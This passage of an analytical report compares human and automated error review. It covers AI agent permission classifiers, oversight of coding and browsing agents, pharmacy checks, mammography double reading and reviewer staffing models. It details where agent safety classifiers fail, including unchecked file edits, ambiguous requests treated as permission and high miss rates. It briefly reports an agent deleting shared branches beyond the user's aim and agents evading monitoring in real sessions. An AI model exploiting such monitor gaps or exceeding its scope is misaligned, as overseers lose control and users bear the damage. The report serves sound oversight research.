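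Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers real work, but users chose the mode themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions contain more of the work that could cause serious harm, so they could have the worse record even if people check actions better than auto mode does.

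The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 63 in each mode contained serious harm. If the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. The published figures don't include the number of sessions in each mode or the number flagged, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from differences in flagging.

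### When the request itself is ambiguous

Some commands are dangerous only because they go beyond what the user wanted. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated lines of work on a project). The agent started deleting branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk of the task wasn't. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones. More than a third of the 253 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. But among the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe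 ones.

The classifier blocked about 30% of the dangerous actions and 32% of the safe ones. Its d′ was therefore about zero, and blocking three actions in ten at random would have worked as well. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions. Combined with the 0.4% false alarm rate, that gives a d′ of about 3.6.

The choice of dangerous actions probably explains most of this difference. Ji and colleagues deliberately looked for hard cases. They describe the 17% miss rate as a result on production traffic, but it comes from only 52 selected actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of these actions were included because an employee had refused them, so the sample over-represents dangers that people notice.

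When the classifier missed one of these 52 actions, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Users should have an advantage, because they know what they meant by "old branches". The testers in the August experiment lacked this advantage because the projects weren't theirs. Anthropic says that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression", and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

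Nobody seems to have given the ambiguous actions to people, so the test doesn't show that users would catch more of them. The test also dates from April 2026, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier before August. The classifier's miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after work with the safety company Apollo Research. But those attacks were malicious, so the improvement doesn't show that the classifier got better at judging what a vague request allows.

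### Hidden errors in an agent's work

An agent can also do harm by handing over faulty work that looks finished. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch such faults. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills were asked to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made an automatic check fail in two, and contained a silent error that passed the check in the other two. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

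Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results, or 39%. Errors they noticed but failed to fix counted as misses, so they may have noticed somewhat more than 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so a different choice of errors could have produced a very different average.

This is nearly three times the catch rate in the August experiment, even though the errors were harder to see. The participants had to deliver working code, spent minutes rather than seconds on each task, and encountered a silent error in one task out of three, all of which would tend to raise the catch rate. The study is therefore better evidence about people reviewing finished work than about people clicking through prompts.

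Participants' confidence was almost no help in telling catches from misses. They missed the error in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who caught one silent error and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost one point higher, on average, for the task where they caught the error.

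People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Checking for longer may well help, but some of the extra five minutes must have gone into fixing the error, so the gap exaggerates the effect.

Programming skill seems to have mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did.

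Feedback may also help. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their catch rate rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain part of the rise. People also seemed more alert after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent errors in the task right after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The size of this drop is very uncertain because the 11 tasks came from six people and the paper's totals imply one more catch than the two groups contain.

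### Supervising an agent on the web

People also miss errors when an agent browses websites for them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology company three tasks to run at once, such as calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical faults, 16 ended with a wrong result. One participant ordering a pizza and side dishes believed the agent's log that three items were in the cart, although the browser showed only two.

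These 16 are escaped errors. The study doesn't report how many errors the participants caught along the way, so it can't provide a catch rate. In a later experiment, also with 12 people, a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster, but it didn't make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. When participants using this display missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the older display. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

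Supervision worked better in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which studied web pages designed to manipulate people, for instance by hiding terms or preselecting options. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they were supervising an agent. This was largely because they had a low threshold for stopping the agent, and often ended the task when it did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the full terms and conditions. Participants tended to watch only the part of the page the agent was using. Eight of them described switching between the agent's written plan and the live browser, and often missing actions that went by quickly.

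### Do people follow the software's mistakes?

The eye-tracking trial with 30 pharmacists tested directly for automation bias by having pill-checking software give them deliberately imperfect advice. Of every 100 bottles, the software approved 2 that contained the wrong pills and rejected 16 that were correctly filled. Half the pharmacists saw only the software's assessment of each pill feature, such as colour and shape, and the other half also saw a graph of its confidence.

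Lester and colleagues conclude that the graph protected pharmacists against bad advice to approve a wrong fill. Each pharmacist saw only two bottles with such advice. Pharmacists rejected 25 of 30 (83.3%) with the graph and 23 of 30 (76.7%) without it, and a difference of two decisions can't support that conclusion.

Together, the two groups caught 48 (80%) of the 60 wrong fills that the software had approved. Pharmacists working without advice caught 81.2% of wrong fills. These rates give no sign that the bad advice made pharmacists miss more errors, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected with only 60 decisions.

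Wrong advice to reject had a clearer effect. Without advice, the pharmacists wrongly rejected 5.4% of correct fills. When the software advised them to reject a correct fill, they did so 13.8% of the time with the graph and 18.8% without it. Some of this increase may be due to harder images, because the researchers used images that the software had actually misidentified for these cases, and different images for the work without advice. The pharmacists still overruled the wrong advice more than 80% of the time.

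Combining the published rates shows what each side contributed.

| Who decided | Wrong fills stopped | Correct fills stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists alone | 81% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Software alone | 92% | 21% | 2.2 |
| Pharmacists with the software's verdict | 91% | 5% | 3.0 |
| Pharmacists with the verdict and the graph | 95% | 8% | 3.1 |

Pharmacists using the software did better than the pharmacists or the software alone. The software raised their catch rate, and they removed most of its false alarms and caught 80% of what it missed. In the August experiment, people would have added almost nothing to the classifier, because they caught only 5% of the commands it missed.

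One likely reason is that the pharmacists could check the software's advice against photographs of the filled bottle and the correct pill, while a permission prompt shows a command without its effects. Tsai and colleagues found that pharmacists typically looked at the photograph of the bottle for 1.30 seconds when the advice was wrong and 0.81 seconds when it was right. This suggests they noticed a conflict and looked again, though they could also have looked longer because those pictures were harder to judge.

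The trial also gave the pharmacists good reasons to stay alert. Nearly a quarter of the bottles were wrong, the software's advice was wrong 18 times in 100, and the pharmacists learned after each bottle whether they and the software had been right. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) found that pharmacists' trust fell more after the software made a mistake than it rose after a correct judgement. In normal use, the software identifies over 98% of pills correctly, and a pharmacist might go days without seeing it make a serious mistake. Pharmacists might then rely on it more and catch a smaller share of its errors, although there would be far fewer errors.

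## Which working arrangements raise the catch rate?

The best-supported way to catch more errors is to add a second reader who doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first. In a Swedish randomised trial, breast screening with AI support found more cancers than standard double reading and cut radiologists' work by 44%. Scales and barcode scanners can also catch mistakes that nobody could see. The evidence for limiting workload is much weaker, and letting low-risk items through unchecked can easily lower the catch rate.

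### A hundred slides a day

A cervical smear is a sample of cells that a laboratory screener examines under a microscope for changes that can lead to cancer. In 1987, The Wall Street Journal reported on women harmed because laboratories had missed such changes. *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* (Birdsong, 2012) reports that screeners at some of these laboratories read about 200 slides a day or more. Congress passed a law in 1988, and the regulations that followed set a maximum of 100 slides a day over at least eight hours, or one slide every 4.8 minutes.

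Birdsong thinks regulators clearly needed a limit, but he acknowledges that they had no robust data for the number. The pathologist Ann Moriarty says the original numbers were "just decided upon without any scientific backing" (Paxton 2010, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*).

The most direct test came two decades later, when laboratories were using imaging systems that pick out 22 spots on each slide. A screener who sees nothing abnormal in those spots can clear the slide, but otherwise must examine all of it. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (2010), Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues had three screeners speed up in stages over eight weeks, from about 88 slides a day to 118. Other staff then rescreened every slide.

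According to the paper, the share of slides called abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, although the screeners' individual counts for the last stage add up to 267 of 3,107, or 8.6%. Rescreening found 11 missed abnormalities from the first stage and 21 from the last, which implies that the catch rate fell from 96% to 93%. But rescreening may find only about 30% of misses. If there were three times as many misses in each stage as rescreening found, the catch rate fell from about 90% to 81%.

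Chance could explain the rise in misses (P = 0.08). Elsheikh and colleagues get a P value below 0.01 by tripling the number of misses, but multiplying a count doesn't reduce its uncertainty. In each stage, the screeners found 24 of the most serious precancerous changes, so there is little sign that they missed more of those.

In interviews, the screeners said they had sped up by treating doubtful changes as normal, which means they raised their threshold for calling a change abnormal. They were going so fast that they sometimes couldn't tell whether the yeast they remembered was on the current slide or two slides back.

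This study doesn't directly support the federal limit, because inspectors count slides differently. They count a slide as half if the screener looks only at the 22 spots, and as one and a half if the screener then examines the whole slide. By that method, the screeners' starting pace was 66 slides a day and their fastest was about 83, well within the limit of 100. The American Society of Cytopathology recommends that laboratories average no more than 70, according to Elsheikh (2015). ASCT's *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012) also favours a figure of about 70 but asks for a comprehensive study. By contrast, New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposes raising the state's own limit from 80 smears a day to 100, without citing accuracy data for either number.

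Unlike a ban on pharmacy quotas, a cap limits the work itself, so it requires more staff time. Going from 118 slides a day back to 88 would take about a third more screeners. A cap can also turn into a target. Laboratories have to set each screener's limit according to performance, but an inspector told Paxton that he thought 95% to 99% of screeners had their limits set at the maximum. He had never seen a laboratory notice on its own that someone had gone over the limit. Moriarty credits the caps with much of the improvement since 1988, though laboratories also adopted other checks, such as reviewing old slides.

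A workload cap gives screeners more time, but abnormal slides remain just as rare. Birdsong warns that as vaccination makes cervical disease rarer, screeners may miss a larger share of it.

### What a second reader adds

Suppose two readers each catch a share c of the errors, and either of them can stop an item. If they err independently, an error escapes only when both miss it, so together they catch

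1 − (1 − c)²

Two readers who each catch 70% would then catch 91%. In practice they will catch less, because some errors are hard for everyone. If the readers are equally good and don't influence each other, but the chance of catching an error varies from one error to the next with variance v, together they catch

1 − (1 − c)² − v

For example, each reader might catch 95% of the easy errors and 45% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Each still catches 70% overall, but the variance in the catch rate across errors is 0.0625, and the pair catches only 85%. In the worst case, both readers miss the same 30%, and the second read adds nothing. In a test of permission prompts for an AI agent, people's misses overlapped with the classifier's to some degree, since people did worst on the commands that the classifier had allowed.

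A second reader also adds false alarms. If each reader wrongly stops 5% of sound items, two independent readers together stop nearly 10%. A single reader who lowered their threshold enough to stop that many sound items would catch 81% of the errors instead of 70%. So about half of the gain from 70% to 91% comes from stopping items more readily, which an employer could achieve without hiring anyone. Screening programmes limit the false alarms through arbitration, in which one or more further readers settle disagreements.

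Double reading is standard in much of European breast screening. It improves the catch rate but doubles radiologists' work, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. A second look can also help in other settings, as it did in the British audit of emergency scans.

Even with double reading, the German breast-screening programme detected only about 70% of cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Most of the rest were probably not reading errors. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers (those diagnosed between a clear screen and the next appointment) on the earlier mammogram. If the same is true of all the cancers the German programme missed, its readers caught about 90% of all the cancers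 visible on its mammograms.

### AI as one of the readers

The strongest evidence on AI support comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,915 Swedish women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read the riskiest. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with no significant rise in false alarms.

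Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then counted the interval cancers. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Together with the cancers found at screening, these figures give a catch rate of about 80% with AI and 74% without.

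Each group had about 53,000 women. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which appear between screens, and chance could easily explain that drop. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared before the next screen. Finding some of them early may still have helped, but others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial is good evidence that AI can replace much of the second reading without more missed cancers, but weaker evidence that it prevents misses.

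ScreenTrustCAD, another trial covered in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, tested replacement more directly by having two radiologists and an AI read the same women's mammograms. One radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). Detection also rose in large German and Danish programmes that introduced AI, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, but neither was a randomised trial.

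*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's system with the first human reader on 115,973 British mammograms. The AI caught 54.1% of the cancers and the reader 43.7%. Both rates are low because the study also counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months after the scan. The AI raised slightly more false alarms (5.7% against 4.8%), but a human reader who raised that many would have caught only about 47%, so most of the AI's advantage came from being better at telling which women had cancer. When the researchers ran the system on new cases at 12 sites, its threshold needed resetting. A hospital that installs such a system without adjusting the threshold might get far more false alarms than it expected, or more misses.

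Arbitration can also undo some of the AI's catches, so a second reader with different blind spots is less useful if the arbitrators share the first reader's. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, which covered 50,000 women, one human reader plus AI did no worse than two human readers, within a margin of 5%. Arbitrators removed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who turned out to have cancer.

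A much larger British trial may settle how well replacing second mammogram readers with AI works in practice. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes plans to enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Planting errors in the queue

Airports measure the catch rate by adding fake threats to X-rays of real bags, and the software can also tell an officer within seconds that they missed one. If an officer catches 80 of 100 fake threats, their true catch rate for threats like these is probably between 71% and 87%.

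Planting errors might also raise the catch rate, because it makes errors more common. Adding 1,000 planted errors to a queue of 10,000 items, 100 of which contain a real error, raises the base rate from 1% to 10%. If the sharp-eyed verifier from the earlier example always uses the most accurate threshold, they catch 46 of the real errors instead of 10. They also have to check 1,000 more items, and they raise about 170 more false alarms.

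Real people adjust less than this. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from the experiment in which radiologists missed fewer of the same cancers when cancer was common.

Officers may also learn to recognise the planted images instead of getting better at finding threats. A gun pasted into an X-ray may look slightly different from a real one, and a collection of images that never changes becomes familiar. An airport can check for this by adding new images and seeing whether officers catch them less often than the old ones.

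American smear screeners have to take tests that differ from their normal work. Congress had asked for testing under normal working conditions as far as practicable. But in the appeal court ruling *Consumer Federation of America and Public Citizen v. U.S. Dept. of Health*, Wald (1996) explains that the regulations set a test pace of 5 slides an hour, with 30% to 60% of them abnormal, while at work screeners could read up to 12.5 an hour, with about 5% abnormal. The court sent these rules back because the agency hadn't justified them properly. Moriarty told Paxton that people had become much better at taking the test, but there was very little evidence of an effect on laboratories' quality. One testing programme uses only slides on which 90% of people agree, which leaves out the subtle cases that screeners are most likely to miss.

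Planting errors in the normal queue tests reviewers at their usual pace and without advance warning, but the people choosing the errors may still be tempted to use easy examples. In a hospital, the software would also have to remove every planted drug order before anyone acted on it.

### When the sorter is wrong

An employer can also sort items by risk and let the simplest ones through unchecked. In one study, pharmacists reviewing 90 drug orders spent an average of 8.0 seconds on low-complexity orders, 23.7 on moderate ones and 18.6 on high-complexity ones, although the differences weren't statistically significant in the main analysis. The study estimated that not reviewing the low-complexity orders would free 4.1 to 7.6 seconds per order, as cited by Ojha, Anderson and colleagues in *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*. For 300 such orders,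 that is 21 to 38 minutes.

The extra time may help pharmacists catch more errors in the remaining orders, but nobody will catch the errors that the sorter lets through. If the sorter clears a share m of the errors, and pharmacists catch a share c of the rest, the overall catch rate is

(1 − m) × c

Suppose pharmacists catch 60% of errors when they check everything. If the sorter clears 5% of the errors, pharmacists have to catch 63% of the rest to catch as many overall, which they might well manage with more time. If it clears 39%, they have to catch 98% of the rest.

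The 39% figure comes from a test at the Mayo Clinic, where Ojha and colleagues ran sorting rules for ten common medicines in the background while pharmacists worked as usual. Pharmacists approved 13,133 orders, and another 271 were changed or cancelled. The rules would have cleared 7,388 of the approved orders and 105 (39%) of those changed or cancelled.

The paper reports that pharmacists approved 98.6% of the orders the rules would have cleared. But they approved 98.0% of all orders, so a sorter that cleared everything would have done almost as well on this measure. The rules also did little to concentrate problem orders in the group left for pharmacists, where 2.8% had been changed or cancelled, compared with 2.0% of all orders.

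But most of the 105 orders were not dangerous. Pharmacists changed the schedule in 51 cases, and in 19 the order was one of a duplicate pair, and the rules and the pharmacist had kept different copies. Ojha and colleagues found no significant safety concern in any of the changes. The rules may therefore be safer than the 39% suggests. However, the test treated the pharmacists' decisions as correct, so it couldn't count errors that both the pharmacists and the rules missed. Such errors are quite possible, since pharmacists passed a quarter of the orders in four seconds or less.

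American hospitals can't freely adopt this kind of sorting because the Joint Commission, which accredits them, requires a pharmacist to review all medication orders, with limited exceptions. The sorting in MASAI was safer because one reader still checked each low-risk mammogram. A pharmacy could also send a random sample of cleared orders to a pharmacist to find out whether the sorter was making mistakes.

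### Scales and scanners instead of eyes

Bucci, Hedrick and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of gravimetric-based technology-assisted workflow for nonhazardous sterile product preparation*, studied a system that weighs medicines as technicians mix them. They report an "error capture rate" of 0.47% before the pharmacy adopted it and 41.48% afterwards. The abstract doesn't give the denominators for these rates, so they may not represent an 88-fold improvement in catching errors.

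We can't tell from these percentages how much the catch rate rose, whichever of the two obvious denominators they use. If they are shares of all errors, the old process caught only one error in 213, and calculating that share would have required knowing how many it missed. If they are shares of preparations, the system found an error in two out of every five, presumably including trivial deviations that nobody had counted before. The earlier figure also comes from a separate study.

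*Impact of technology-assisted versus manual sterile compounding on safety and efficiency* compares two ways of checking drug preparations at a cancer pharmacy in Toronto. Staff checking by eye found the wrong amount of drug in the syringe in 5 of 1,350 preparations (0.4%). With a scale, they found it in 18 of 1,565 (1.2%). If technicians made this mistake equally often with both methods, checks by eye caught at most about a third of the cases, although five detected errors are too few for a precise estimate.

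The scale also detected 11 cases in which too little of the drug had reached the final container. Visual checks detected none, because nobody can see how much of a clear liquid has gone into a bag. Without an instrument, d′ is zero for this kind of mistake, so neither more time nor a second reader would help.

The study can't give a full catch rate for either method, because the observers recorded only the errors that staff or the system detected. Staff found five wrong-drug errors when working manually and none with the new system, but this difference is also hard to interpret because the system doesn't record mistakes that the first barcode scan stops.

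Mixing took 80 seconds longer per preparation with the system, while the pharmacist's physical check took 8 seconds less. At about 55 preparations a day, that adds 73 minutes of work for technicians and saves pharmacists 7. The system couldn't weigh medicines whose density was unknown. Weighing a bag can show whether it matches the order, but not whether the order is right for the patient.

### Did pharmacists in Nanning catch four times as many errors?

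Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control*, studied a centre in Nanning, China, that mixes intravenous drugs for a large hospital. In 2018, pharmacists flagged 94 of 39,798 prescriptions that screening software had approved (0.24%). After the centre reorganised their work, the same pharmacists flagged 400 of 39,810 (1.00%).

Several things changed between the two periods. Pharmacists began updating the software regularly, telling doctors about their mistakes and analysing those mistakes every month. Doctors also had to start submitting most prescriptions the day before, which left more time for review. The biggest change may have been the recheck itself, which the description of the old workflow doesn't mention. If pharmacists weren't routinely rechecking prescriptions in 2018, the study mostly compares a systematic check with an occasional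 one.

Some of the extra flags may have been false alarms. Chen and colleagues don't report any independent review of the flags, or how often doctors agreed with them. Pharmacists who knew that managers were tracking the number of flags might have started flagging borderline prescriptions. If all 400 flags were correct and the error rate stayed the same, the pharmacists had previously been catching at most 24% of errors. If most of the extra flags were false alarms, the catch rate may hardly have changed.

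Better software and feedback to doctors should have left fewer errors for pharmacists to find, so the increase probably reflects closer checking or a lower threshold for flagging prescriptions. A blinded review of flagged and unflagged prescriptions from both periods could distinguish the two. The most plausible lesson for other pharmacies is that people find more errors when they have time set aside for checking, but this study can't separate the effect of that time from the effects of the other changes.

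The table ranks the arrangements by the strength of the evidence that they raise or maintain the catch rate, not by the size of the effect.

| Arrangement | Best evidence | Likely effect on the catch rate | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI support for human readers | Randomised trial of 105,915 women | At least as high as with two readers, with 44% less reading | Software, threshold checks | Arbitrators overrule correct catches |
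| Second human reader | Long use in breast screening; British audit of emergency scans | Higher, but less than the independence formula predicts | Twice the reading | Both readers miss the same errors |
| Scales and barcodes | Comparison of about 2,900 preparations | Much higher for wrong amounts | 80 seconds more mixing per preparation | Can't tell whether the order is right |
| Cap on throughput | Three smear screeners working at rising speeds | Probably higher if the old pace was too fast | More staff | The cap becomes a target |
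| Planted errors | Indirect, from experiments on rarity | Possibly higher; also measures the catch rate | Extra items to check | People learn to spot the plants |
| Pharmacists rechecking software approvals | Before-and-after study with several changes at once | Unknown, because nobody checked the flags | Pharmacists' time | More flags may mean more false alarms |
| Letting low-risk items through unchecked | Simulation with ten medicines | Could rise or fall | Building and updating the rules | Nobody sees the errors the sorter clears |

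## How many reviewers would AI agents need, and what would they catch?

If AI agents took a million actions a day, checking every one would take about 926 human reviewers. If those reviewers did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, they would stop about 14 of every 100 dangerous actions. If an action classifier checked everything first and people reviewed only what it blocked, the team would shrink to about 34. But they would never see the dangerous actions that the classifier allowed, and they could wrongly release some that it blocked. Several inputs are guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so a company should use its own numbers in the formulas.

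### The formulas and their inputs

The first formula gives the size of the team:

reviewers needed = N × t / (3,600 × h)

N is the number of actions a day, t is the number of seconds a reviewer spends on each, and h is the number of productive hours in a reviewer's day. The 3,600 converts hours into seconds. The second formula gives the number of dangerous actions that get through:

escaped errors = N × p × (1 − c)

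Here p is the base rate and c is the catch rate.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 1,000,000 | Assumed |
| Base rate | 1 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| Productive hours per reviewer | 6 | Assumed |
| Time per action when people check everything | 20 seconds | Assumed |
| Time per blocked action | 3 minutes | Assumed |
| People's catch rate on all actions | 13.6% | Anthropic's August experiment |
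| People's false alarm rate on all actions | 3% | Assumed, from the share of prompts that users refuse |
| Classifier's catch rate | 89% | Anthropic's August experiment |
| Classifier's false alarm rate | 0.4% | An earlier test by Anthropic |
| People's catch rate on blocked actions | 80% | Assumed, close to that of pharmacists checking pills |
| People's false alarm rate on blocked actions | 5% | Assumed, from the same pharmacists |

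The base rate is the weakest of these, because nobody seems to have published the share of ordinary agent actions that are dangerous. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them. If every session has 200 actions and each session with a severe case contains one dangerous action, then one action in 10,000 is dangerous. But the 200 is another guess, and a session with a severe case may well contain several dangerous actions.

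### A person checks everything

Reviewing a million agent actions a day at 20 seconds each takes 20 million seconds. A reviewer with six productive hours a day has 21,600 seconds, so the company needs 926 reviewers at work each day. If each reviewer works 220 days a year and the agents run every day, the company has to employ about 1,540.

This team stops about 14 of the 100 dangerous actions. It also blocks about 30,000 sound actions, or roughly 2,200 for each dangerous one it stops.

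Each reviewer would check 1,080 actions a day, see a dangerous one about every nine working days and catch one about every 68 working days. Staying alert would be hard. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% after 50 prompts, and these reviewers would reach 50 actions in 17 minutes. If they caught 17% of the dangerous actions in those 17 minutes and 5% for the rest of the day, the whole team would stop about six of the 100.

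### A classifier checks first

In the second case, the classifier screens all one million actions and sends only the ones it blocks to people. It blocks 89 of the 100 dangerous actions and about 4,000 of the sound ones. Checking these roughly 4,089 actions at three minutes each takes about 34 reviewers.

The other 11 dangerous actions go ahead without human review. If reviewers keep 80% of the 89 blocked dangerous actions blocked, they release the other 18, so 29 go ahead in total, compared with 11 under the classifier alone. Reviewers who can only overrule blocks can't raise the catch rate, and each dangerous action they release lowers it. But the company's 34 reviewers also release about 3,800 sound actions that the classifier wrongly blocked, or about 210 for each dangerous one they release.

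Those reviewers would have more reason to keep looking than the 926, because about one blocked action in 46 is dangerous, instead of one in 10,000. They would also have nine times as long to review each action. These advantages matter because the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. Reviewers who did no better would release 76 of the 89 dangerous actions that the classifier catches in every 100, so the classifier and reviewers together would stop only 13.

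Anthropic's test measured the 0.4% false alarm rate on 10,000 actions, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 0.5%. The version of the classifier that blocked 89% of dangerous commands in August may also have a different rate.

Some evidence suggests that fewer actions would be blocked in practice. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block. At a 0.4% false alarm rate, about 55% of 200-action sessions should include at least one block. If 10% did, roughly one action in 2,000 would be blocked, and the million actions would need only four or five reviewers. But Gusto's sessions may be shorter than 200 actions. The classifier also doesn't check file reads or edits inside the project, so it can block fewer actions.

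### How many blocks need a person?

Companies can let agents handle some blocked actions without human review. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex runs in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and a second agent reviews any action that would go beyond those limits. In an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, Codex found another way forward in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

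A million actions would produce 300 requests to people, enough work for two or three reviewers. The reviewing agent refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, close to the 89% for Anthropic's classifier. The two were tested on different cases, so these figures don't show that they are equally good.

A stricter classifier would give reviewers far more work. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the classifier in the coding tool Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. If a classifier with that block rate reviewed all million actions and a person checked every block, the company would need 333 reviewers. But Cursor's classifier reviews only a small share of actions. If that share were 7.2%, as in OpenAI's snapshot, the company would need 24 reviewers. The 4% includes actions that the classifier was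 right to block, so it isn't a false alarm rate.

### Changing the inputs

The next table changes one input at a time. For simplicity, it assumes that reviewers are equally accurate however long they spend on each action, which is unlikely.

| Change | Reviewers, people check everything | Dangerous actions that escape | Reviewers, classifier first | Dangerous actions that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
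| None | 926 | 86 of 100 | 34 | 29 of 100 |
| Base rate of 1 in 1,000 | 926 | 864 of 1,000 | 41 | 288 of 1,000 |
| Base rate of 1 in 100,000 | 926 | 9 of 10 | 33 | 3 of 10 |
| Half the time per action | 463 | 86 of 100 | 17 | 29 of 100 |
| Three times the time per action | 2,778 | 86 of 100 | 102 | 29 of 100 |
| People catch 40% | 926 | 60 of 100 | 34 | 64 of 100 |
| People catch 95% | 926 | 5 of 100 | 34 | 15 of 100 |

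The base rate hardly affects the size of either team, because nearly all the work is checking sound actions, but it does determine how much harm gets through. A company can therefore use these formulas to hire the right number of reviewers without knowing whether nine dangerous actions will get through each day or 864.

In the last two rows, having people check every action stops more dangerous actions than having them check only those the classifier blocks. This is always true if people are equally accurate in both arrangements, because the classifier's misses add to theirs. Putting the classifier first stops more only if people check blocked actions much more accurately than they check a stream of routine ones. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on agents.

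### Why reviewers need spare time

The team-size formula assumes that reviewers are busy every minute. This works when actions can wait until the next day, but agents that stop and wait for an answer need reviewers with time to spare.

Suppose one reviewer answers requests from a small group of agents. Each request takes three minutes on average, and requests arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait before the reviewer starts on a request is

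wait = t × u / (1 − u)

where t is the average time per request and u is the share of the reviewer's time that is busy.

| Share of time busy | Requests an hour | Average wait | Average number of agents stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 3 minutes | 1 |
| 80% | 16 | 12 minutes | 4 |
| 90% | 18 | 27 minutes | 9 |
| 95% | 19 | 57 minutes | 19 |

Going from 18 requests an hour to 19 adds half an hour to the average wait. The reviewer can't use idle time to get ahead on later requests, so a cluster of requests creates a backlog, and a reviewer who is nearly always busy takes a long time to clear it. If requests arrive as fast as the reviewer can handle them, the backlog never clears. In practice the queue can't grow forever, because agents are idle while they wait for review and send no new requests.

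A large team that shares one queue does much better because any free reviewer can take the next request. For the 4,089 blocked actions spread over six hours, the same kind of model gives an average wait of about a minute with 36 reviewers and less than 20 seconds with 38. Two to four extra people would be enough if requests always arrived at the same average rate.

Busy hours are a bigger problem. The 36 reviewers can handle 720 requests an hour, and about 682 normally arrive. If 50% more than usual arrive in one hour, about 300 are left over. After that, the team can clear only 38 more requests an hour than arrive, so the backlog lasts nearly eight hours. A team of 45 would have a smaller backlog and clear it in about half an hour. A company whose agents mostly run in office hours therefore has to staff for the busiest hour rather than the daily average.

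### What waiting does to the decision

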